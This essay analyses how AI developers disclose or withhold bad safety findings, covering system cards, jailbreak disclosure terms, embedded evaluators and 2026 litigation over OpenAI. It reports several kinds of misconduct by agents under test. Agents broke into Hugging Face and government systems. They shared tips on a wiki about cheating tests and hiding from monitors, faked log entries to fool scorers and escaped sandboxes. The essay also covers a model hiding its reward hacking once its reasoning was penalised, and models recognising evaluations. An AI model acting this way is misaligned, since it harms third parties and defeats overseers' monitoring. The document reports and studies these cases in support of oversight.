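A developer usually publishes its main findings in a system card when it releases a model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages. It covers help with weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and the risk that people lose control of the model.

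The developer chooses the tests, runs most of them and writes the system card that summarizes the results. The card is therefore good evidence of the problems it reports, since a company has little reason to invent them, but weaker evidence that the model has no others. The results are hard to compare because companies use different tests, and they can overstate the danger to customers when the developer tests a model without its usual safeguards.

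Some developers also publish risk reports, which cover several models at once. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped the company's notice. It also lists ways this conclusion could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes. Other findings appear in research papers, blog posts about incidents and reports by outside evaluators. For example, METR published an assessment on 5 November 2026 of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research (linked in Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models*, 2026).

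### Unflattering results

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this text for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalised a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

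Anyone who read only the model's reasoning would have thought the model had improved. Google cited this result as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. GM's safety meetings left a similarly misleading record because no one took notes.

Anthropic's November 2026 results for Claude Mythos 5.2 were more favourable. The company deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach, and counted how often models used passwords or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, launched in June, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Kovacs (2026) also reported the improvement in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*.

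Some of that improvement may be an effect of the testing, because a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and said this made its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

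Anthropic's most serious findings came from its old test records. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which its models might have reached the internet. Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which describes three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

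That search had missed some records. In August, while preparing files for METR, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. It then searched about 481 million records, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four cases again and no others as serious. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

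A company can hold information about a hazard for months without noticing it. Anthropic held the record of the fourth case from January but found it only after a rival's incident prompted a search and an outside evaluator needed files. In a negligence suit over that case, a court might have had to decide whether Anthropic should have looked sooner. The wider search is reassuring about this type of incident, but it looked for signs of internet access, so it could have missed other kinds of misbehaviour. It also relied on Claude to review the records of Claude models.

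The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident on 4 August. It had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and in nine of 43 attempts the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model was running without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases. Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on 23 October.

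The incidents changed Anthropic's overall assessment. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, because the disclosures had made the company less certain. Three weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that this model had refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model compared. That test left out the extra safeguards in customers' versions.

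Some of these findings were easier to publish than others. Other developers could learn from Google's mistake. The 39% figure was for a model that Anthropic had since replaced, and the British institute had already disclosed its incident. The four cases in Anthropic's old records are stronger evidence of candour, because outsiders might never have connected them with Claude.

Publishing a result also lets outsiders dispute the developer's interpretation of it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card for those models, has a section titled "We Are Being Gaslit Here" about one of the risks.

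### Late reports and unpublished research

Ezell and Bucknall's four practices are information generation, information visibility, perceived information credibility and information acknowledgment. Most of the evidence about AI developers concerns visibility, meaning who sees a finding and when. Visibility covers both a report published three weeks late and a study that a company suppresses, so the category alone is a poor guide to how serious a case is.

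Several system cards have been late or missing. In March 2025, Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and published a short card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July, and its card followed in August. Such delays now carry more legal risk. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the time they release a new frontier model.

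A safety report can look late if the delay is counted from the model's announcement rather than its release. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September as "rolling out soon", and Google published its safety post on 13 October. The 13-day gap would matter only if customers were using the model during that time.

Unpublished research is harder to find out about. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make Gemini look bad. In July 2025, Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote that much of OpenAI's safety work was unpublished.

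Neither account shows that the unpublished work contained bad news. A company might leave a result unpublished because it is too minor to be worth the time to write up, or because it would help people misuse a model. But a company that can withhold a paper for commercial reasons can also withhold a finding about dangerous capabilities, and outsiders would not know which it had done.

### Terms for outside testers

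Some developers pay outsiders to look for "jailbreaks", ways of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the terms of the programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic run for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. Researchers must sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to disclose a flaw without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed it. OpenAI's covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. If the same flaw affects several companies' models, it is unclear whether the researcher may tell the other companies.

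These terms resemble a secret settlement over a faulty switch, except that publishing an unfixed jailbreak could help someone build a weapon, while publishing the settlement would only help other victims. That danger justifies secrecy only until the company has fixed the flaw.

Anthropic has a more open programme for jailbreaks that affect cybersecurity. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because Anthropic set up this programme after the US government reportedly forced it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 over the model's hacking abilities.

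Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their schemes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper says he emailed a jailbreak to xAI in October 2025, at the address the company gives for such reports, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave, who runs a nonprofit that tests models, have an interest in better terms for testers. They propose letting researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed, and letting them inform governments and other affected developers.

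Developers also decide how severe a reported jailbreak is, often by criteria they do not publish. This is closer to Ezell and Bucknall's third practice, influencing how much weight people give to evidence. A company that graded every flaw below critical could truthfully announce that nobody had found a critical flaw.

### What companies tell investors

Whether companies fail to acknowledge a risk is easier to measure, because researchers can compare their statements with events that are already public. Allmendinger and colleagues began with 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 financial filings by 328 companies. They used two language models to sort the incidents and the filings' warnings about AI into 24 types of risk, and checked samples against a human's judgment. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident.

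In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors about this type of harm. In the same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Alphabet did not disclose this type of risk in its filings before or after the changes.

Companies have become much more willing to name types of risk. The share of incidents whose type they never mentioned fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But they seldom admit that an incident has happened. They report very few themselves, and they revised a warning to mention the specific incident in only 23 of the 1,901 cases. Meta, for example, added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already materialised.

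Companies' filings anticipated only 1% of harms to society at large, and chance does not explain why the share was so low. When Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents within each year, the filings would have anticipated 29% of these harms on average. The gap also appeared within individual companies, including Alphabet and Microsoft.

The study leaves out two of the most relevant developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, because it covers only companies registered with the SEC. The databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. The study also relies on incidents that reached the press. Companies have little need to tell investors what they have already read in the news, so a low rate of self-reporting does not mean that companies would hide private test results. The study does not count system cards or incident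 posts, where developers are more likely to discuss failures in detail.

### Models used inside the company

Developers use their most capable models in their own research, sometimes before anyone outside the company can use them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) found little public information about this internal use. California's law and the EU's code of practice both require developers to report on it, but neither specifies which details they must give or make public.

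Developers have volunteered some facts about how they use their own models. OpenAI has said that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug a training run. Anthropic has said that its staff used an early Mythos model widely in the later stages of that model's development, and that using it made them four times as productive on average. These statements show that the models do important work, but not how closely anyone supervises it.

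Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose how long models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and who has access. They accept that the details could help competitors, attackers or a misaligned model trying to evade its safeguards, so they propose that developers publish summaries and give the rest to regulators and trusted outsiders. They concede that a developer could still suffer if a regulator found some internal use alarming.

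Anthropic's August risk report discloses more than most of these examples. It covers unreleased models and includes a long appendix on how the company monitors internal use and the limitations of that monitoring.

### Evaluators inside the company

Ezell and Bucknall list seven kinds of remedy for harmful information practices, including protecting whistleblowers, changing liability rules, requiring experiments and moving risk assessments outside the company. Two others would have opposite effects, since limiting confidentiality would expose more findings, while expanding legal privileges, as Taylor proposed, would keep more of them out of court.

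Developers have begun to let outsiders work inside their offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two early attempts. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved or directly see the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

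Both companies have since made broader agreements, which Anthropic describes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 | What Charnock and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Several organisations where one lacks the expertise |
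| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each evaluator | Equal to that of staff who do similar work, with reasons for any refusal |
| Control over publication | Anthropic cannot veto reports | Evaluators publish independently | Evaluators keep editorial control and report at least quarterly |
| Redactions and delays | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | A narrow right to redact sensitive information |

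Anthropic's terms for METR look closer to the recommendation, but its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's right to redact confidential information may be broader, because almost everything inside a company is confidential in some sense, including the fact that a safeguard failed. Much depends on how OpenAI uses that right, and its agreements are too recent to judge.

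Delaying a warning can matter as much as redacting it. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and replaced it ten weeks later, on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). At that pace, a warning delayed by three months could appear only after the model's successor. OpenAI can only request a delay, but an evaluator that hopes to be invited back may find it hard to refuse.

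Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to state whether a redaction affects their conclusions. A redaction that readers cannot see is as ambiguous as a firm's silence. If the evaluator marks the gap as important, readers know that the company has withheld something that matters.

Without access to developers' internal test records, outsiders cannot count the findings that developers never published. Suppose one developer runs 200 tests, gets 20 bad results and publishes them all, while another runs 50 tests, gets 10 bad results and publishes 2. The first appears to have ten times as many problems, although its models failed half as often and it hid nothing. Readers cannot tell from the published results which developer is more dangerous or more honest, because they don't know how many tests each one ran or how many results it left unpublished.

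An evaluator who can read a developer's internal test results could report those two numbers without describing any dangerous finding in detail. The count would still leave out tests the developer chose not to run.

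## How OpenAI's loss-of-control incidents became public

In 2026, while OpenAI was training and testing agents built on its models, the agents broke into or misused several other organisations' computers. The public learned of these incidents piecemeal over four months. OpenAI announced some, and victims, journalists and outside researchers revealed the rest. California is now suing OpenAI, partly on the basis of what the company itself published.

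### The breach at Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems over a weekend and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company said it had detected the intrusion with its own AI tools and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know which model was behind it. It published the disclosure before it had worked out whether any customers were affected, and promised to contact any who were, as required.

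OpenAI (2026) identified the attacker on 21 July, announcing that its own models had carried out the attack while it was testing their hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July prompted an investigation, and staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, about a day before the announcement.

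OpenAI disclosed its role quickly, but staying silent would have been risky. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and had hired forensic specialists, so it might have traced the attack to OpenAI without help.

It is unclear whether OpenAI or Hugging Face noticed the activity first. OpenAI wrote in July that its security team had discovered the activity itself. California's lawyers write that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. The alert on 19 July was OpenAI's own, but it came three days after Hugging Face's public announcement, which may have helped OpenAI's staff make the connection.

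On 28 July, OpenAI added that its models had also used four accounts on four other services, which it did not name. A day later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the incident had involved Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal said that its platform was not compromised and that a customer had left a system open to anyone on the internet.

The UK AI Security Institute's 4 August disclosure about Mythos 5 also covered OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That model took two of the 19 actions the institute recorded against real people and organisations, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). OpenAI published its own account of these and other incidents in tests run by outsiders, and stressed that the test conditions did not reflect ordinary use.

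Two longer reports on the Hugging Face attack followed on 26 August. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) of METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

OpenAI made two damaging admissions in its own report. An internal team had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand how significant this was. OpenAI also wrote that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but the company had not run such monitoring on these tests.

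No American law clearly required OpenAI to publish either fact, and both could help a plaintiff. The first bears on what the company knew before the attack. The second identifies a precaution that OpenAI believes would have worked, which would matter under Learned Hand's test for negligence.

### Older incidents emerge

The outside investigators focused on the week of the attack, so they could report little about earlier incidents. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, thought OpenAI's terms had made a genuinely independent investigation impossible.

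On 4 September, the Nightingale collective, a group of researchers, reported that OpenAI's agents had spent about two months using DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming site, to share tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, writes that the agents had made more than 15,000 edits and that about half of their accounts had names referring to OpenAI. This made the activity easy to trace. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI viewed the site, which the researchers took as a sign that the company had found out and shut the agents down.

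Reuters reported the same day that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks. Its anonymous sources said that people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation, according to a passage quoted by the blogger Willison. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that the company confirmed the incident the next day. OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the incident. It argued that the wiki resembled cases of misalignment it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting them. Employees had told Reuters that executives pressed them to keep quiet, and OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so.

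On 9 September, Nolan (2026) reported other incidents in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. A week later, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary framework for disclosing such behaviour, along with six reports of incidents from the previous six months.

On 23 September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that OpenAI's agents had broken into a government portal holding data on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) dates the breach to 18 June. The agents did not reach anyone's medical records, but the government did not learn of the breach for almost three months (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026). OpenAI apologised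 on 29 September and accepted that it should have notified the government sooner after discovering the breach. On 2 October, OpenAI itself disclosed a hack of another Australian agency (ABC News, *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*, 2026).

| | When it happened | When the public learned of it | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' use of the German wiki | About two months, continuing into June | 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
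| First warning signs inside OpenAI | Late May | 26 August | OpenAI |
| Breach of the Medicare portal | 18 June | 23 September | Australia's prime minister |
| Breach of Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July, with OpenAI's role following on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |

The Hugging Face breach was the last of these incidents to happen but the first to become public. One likely reason is that Hugging Face is a technology company that could detect an attack and had users to warn. DseWiki's moderators also noticed something odd and began deleting the agents' pages in June, but that incident did not become public for months.

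### Whether the law required disclosure

California's was the only one of the three state laws on frontier AI in force in July. The breach caused no injuries or catastrophic damage, so Arnold and Llerena apply only the law's category for deception by a model. They divide that category into three conditions.

One condition is that the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, thought this arguable because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues later found that at least 20% of the agents they studied were clearly interested in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained faked passages, all minor. But the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer that marked their test, not OpenAI's staff, so whether the condition is met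 may depend on whether a scorer counts as one of the developer's controls.

The deception must also have occurred outside a test designed to provoke it. Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably meets this condition, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills in a closed environment and had not planned for an attack on a real company.

Finally, the incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. They consider this the hardest condition to satisfy, since a breach with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of 50 casualties or $1bn of damage. Because a reportable incident must meet all three conditions, they conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report this one.

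The state could reply by citing OpenAI's later description of the breach. The company called it a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents could now take dangerous actions no human had directed. A developer that described the same events as a minor testing fault would find it easier to argue that the law did not apply.

Even if the breach was reportable, the law would have added little to what the public learned, because OpenAI would have had 15 days to send the state a short report and it published a fuller account within two days of the alert. A broader duty to report would have mattered more for the wiki and the Australian portal. Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events.

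European law may have required more disclosure. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki, but would not say when. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents does not clearly fit the EU code of practice's categories of security breach and serious harm. If the report arrived before Reuters published its story, a regulator knew about the incident before the public did.

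Two members of the US Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had also written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer.

### Company warnings as evidence in court

Unlike the two congressmen, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could issue subpoenas. He sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. No court has yet tested these claims.

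Bonta argues that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable". As evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger, he cites its warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, and material it published after the breach. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, mentions two examples: an October report that agents working inside the company could disable its monitoring, and a later research report that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable.

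The state's other main argument is that OpenAI deceived the public by promising secure test environments and constant oversight. Each unflattering report OpenAI publishes makes it easier for the state to prove that the company knew of a risk, but harder to prove that it misled people about that risk afterwards.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The company's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July, and said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. His claim of constructive engagement seems to conflict with Bonta's account of the subpoenas, and outsiders cannot tell which is accurate without seeing what OpenAI handed over.

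Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same California law against unfair business practices. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, also relies on the companies' own warnings, but much more general ones. It quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

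Such statements are weaker evidence than those in Bonta's case, because a company can say AI might destroy humanity without admitting that it knew a particular test environment was insecure. The nonprofits also quote Anthropic's stock market filing, in which the company warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies selling shares to the public must disclose important risks, so Anthropic could not safely have stayed silent to avoid creating this kind of evidence.

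The incidents in the opening pages of the nonprofits' complaint involve only OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but the nonprofits sued all five companies, including the other three, which had fewer known incidents.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News said in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency was investigating possible consumer protection violations and had reportedly sought documents on incidents and safeguards. Anthropic received a subpoena even though it had voluntarily published its four hacking incidents. But the FTC has not brought a case against either company, and a company that had already published its worst incidents would have less to fear from handing over its files.

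### The price of candour and of silence

Arnold and Llerena warn that while reporting remains voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. The events after 21 July fit that warning. OpenAI's announcement prompted questions from Congress and gave outsiders a reason to look for other incidents. Ben-Shahar's model predicts the same problem for a firm that recalls a product after years of harmful sales.

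Suppose a developer has ten undisclosed incidents, each with a 10% chance of coming out, and each exposure would cost it $50m. If it announces an eleventh and the publicity raises those chances to 30%, it should expect three of the ten to come out instead of one. The announcement therefore adds $100m in expected costs, on top of whatever the eleventh incident costs. The developer could avoid later exposures by disclosing all 11 at once, but it would then have to pay for incidents that might never have come out.

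Staying silent about the other incidents also hurt OpenAI. It had to confirm the wiki incident after its own employees had talked to reporters, and to apologise to a foreign government. Bonta now presents the company's silence as a reason for the court to intervene. OpenAI's earlier disclosure about Hugging Face probably earned it less trust than it would have if the other incidents had come out at the same time.

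It is not yet clear whether the breach or its disclosure hurt OpenAI more. The California case is undecided, and Bonta's complaint covers both incidents that OpenAI disclosed and incidents that others revealed. He might also have sued if Hugging Face had traced the attack by itself, in which case the lawsuit is a result of the breach rather than of OpenAI's announcement. The natural comparison is a similar breach that its developer successfully concealed, but outsiders would not know about it.

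The litigation could supply some of the missing evidence. If the court makes OpenAI describe all of the 80 or more losses of control, outsiders could work out how many involved harm to someone else, and what share of those had been discovered without the company's help. That share would be a rough estimate of the tracing probability, which the economic models have to assume.

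## Whether AI developers gain or lose by publishing bad findings

OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company's computers, so OpenAI faced trouble whether or not it disclosed the break-in. Developers have a freer choice about publishing bad test results for a model that has not yet hurt anyone. A dangerous-capability finding shows that a model could help cause serious harm, for example by helping someone make a weapon. A misalignment finding shows that a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by disabling the software that monitors it. Developers gain and lose different things by publishing each kind of finding.

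### What a developer can gain

Disclosing a dangerous capability can help sell a model, because a model that finds software flaws well enough to alarm its maker is also useful to companies that want to fix their own software. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic announced a large jump in the hacking ability of its Mythos model before releasing it. Misalignment puts buyers off, because nobody wants an agent that uses passwords it was not given. Publishing a misalignment finding helps sales mainly when the developer can report that the problem has shrunk, as Anthropic did with its sandbox tests of Mythos 5.2. A system card that reports many alarming capabilities is therefore weak evidence that the company has been equally open about misalignment.

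Candour can also earn trust. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* describes safety as central to the company's brand, and tells investors to check its share prospectus for serious safety incidents. A reputation for safety also attracts staff. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September with a public warning, had joined because of that reputation, according to the website The State of AI.

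Publishing may also let a developer influence the rules. The EU's code of practice asks developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts do not agree on what qualifies. Regulators may adopt the methods of the first developer to explain its own. But a developer can gain this influence by describing how it tests, without disclosing what it found.

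General warnings earn developers some of the same credit as publishing bad findings, at less risk. The State of AI argues that talking about existential risk had little downside for Anthropic for years and set it apart from competitors, whereas a prospectus exposes the company to liability for what it tells investors. Anthropic's prospectus is more specific than most warnings. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that about 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover threats to the business. The prospectus says that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the company may become less able to measure how well aligned they are.

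Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, still thinks the filing plays down the danger considerably. Both accounts could be right, because a company selling shares has a legal reason to mention every serious risk and a commercial reason to describe it blandly.

### What it can lose

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists reasons a developer might not report risks. Reporting could reveal commercial secrets, damage the developer's reputation or increase its legal liability, while competitors that said nothing would avoid all of this. The lead author did the work at Google DeepMind, so the list probably reflects what developers worry about.

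| Who learns of it | Dangerous-capability finding | Misalignment finding |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Many want the ability for honest work | Many hesitate to let the model into their systems |
| Courts | The developer could foresee misuse, but a criminal shares the blame | The developer knew of the fault, and there may be nobody else to blame |
| Regulators | May restrict who can use the model | May doubt that the developer can control it |
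| Attackers | Details can help them directly | Details help mainly if they expose gaps in monitoring |
| Rival developers | May hurry to match the ability | May find the same fault in their own models |

Regulators' reactions can hurt developers, as when Anthropic reportedly had to suspend access to Claude Fable 5. In June 2026, the company sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against an export control, Fortune (2026) reported. Staying silent might not have prevented the suspension, since anyone with access to a model can test how well it hacks. Misalignment is easier to hide because it may appear only in a developer's own records. Compared with staying silent, developers therefore have more to lose by publishing evidence of misalignment than by publishing evidence of hacking ability. One risk is that a government will use the findings in a lawsuit, as California did with OpenAI's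 reports.

### Customers, bystanders and liability

Suppose a developer discovers that its new model can break into a common type of hospital software. If the developer says nothing, criminals using the model will do $50m of harm to hospitals that are not its customers. If it publishes a warning, the hospitals can protect themselves and the harm falls to $25m. But the warning also helps victims connect attacks with the model, raising the chance that an attack is traced to it from 20% to 60%.

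| The developer's expected damages | Silent | Publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, certain tracing | $50m | $25m |
| Strict liability, uncertain tracing | $10m | $15m |
| Negligence, and courts would find the developer careful either way | $0 | $0 |
| Negligence, and courts treat silence as careless but a warning as reasonable care | $10m | $0 |

If harm is certain to be traced to a strictly liable developer, the developer gains by publishing because it has less harm to pay for. If tracing is uncertain, publishing costs the developer $5m even though it prevents $25m of harm. At these tracing probabilities, the developer would gain only if the warning prevented more than two-thirds of the harm.

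Under negligence, whether a developer gains or loses by publishing a bad finding depends on what courts count as reasonable care. If courts would find the developer careful whether or not it warned people, it has no financial reason to warn them. If courts expect a warning, publishing one removes the developer's liability. But courts might treat the finding as proof that the developer should never have released the model. It would then owe $15m after publishing, as under strict liability, and would do better to stay silent.

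Now suppose the hospitals are the developer's own customers and strict liability applies with uncertain tracing. If the developer publishes, it expects to pay $15m in damages, and its customers pay $10m less for the product because they expect to bear that much harm. If it stays silent, it expects to pay $10m in damages, and customers deduct 80% of whatever harm they suspect from the price they will pay. Publishing is cheaper if customers would otherwise suspect more than about $19m of harm. It is plausible that AI customers would suspect that much, since many are companies with their own security staff.

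Investors who read about a risk can offer less for a company's shares, so the company has to take their fears seriously. The public, however suspicious, has no similar way to penalize a company for staying silent. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus.

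### Whether good records reduce liability

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers would reduce their liability by documenting their safety work thoroughly. American courts can require reasonable care from a company even if its whole industry does less. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand held a tugboat's owner responsible for lost cargo because the tug had no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo.

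Kierans and colleagues infer that courts could use voluntary standards, such as the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, to decide what a reasonable AI developer does. A developer with records showing it met such a standard would have a strong defence. They cite research on nuclear power in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records of how an operator manages risk can significantly reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get.

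Their argument is most convincing for a developer that really is careful. Suppose the silent developer in the hospital example would pay $10m on average if a court found it negligent. Suppose also that without records of its precautions, the chance of that finding is 50% however careful it was, so it expects to pay $5m. If records cut the chance to 10%, it expects to pay $1m, so the records are worth $4m to it.

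But records also expose developers that ignored what they found. In its guidance, NIST suggests that developers have a plan to halt the development or release of a system that poses an unacceptable risk. Kierans and colleagues write that many developers seem to have no such plan, and that those which have publicly acknowledged the dangers could face negligence claims as a result. If records raised a careless developer's chance of losing from 50% to 95%, its expected payment would rise from $5m to $9.5m. A developer that decides whether to keep records before it knows what they will show gains on average from keeping them only if it is more than 53% likely to behave well.

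That difference may be good for society because it rewards care. But juries may not reliably distinguish careful developers from careless ones if they behave like Viscusi's mock jurors. If experts cannot agree on the state of the art in risk modelling, a careful developer also cannot be sure that its records will satisfy a court.

The evidence comes from other industries rather than AI cases, and some of it concerns documentation that is required, not voluntary. Aviation rules require documentation, so every manufacturer creates similar evidence about itself. An AI developer that voluntarily produces records may be the only one with records that plaintiffs can read.

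A developer can document its tests but keep the results private unless someone sues. The defence of reasonable care therefore gives it a reason to test and keep records, but a reason to publish only when the law requires a warning.

### Less liability in return for more study

In *When Less Liability May Mean More Precaution*, Dana (2010) proposed a way to encourage companies to study products containing nanomaterials, engineered particles small enough to pass through some of the body's barriers. His example is a wrinkle cream whose long-term effects nobody knows. The maker can test it before sale, after sale, at both stages or not at all.

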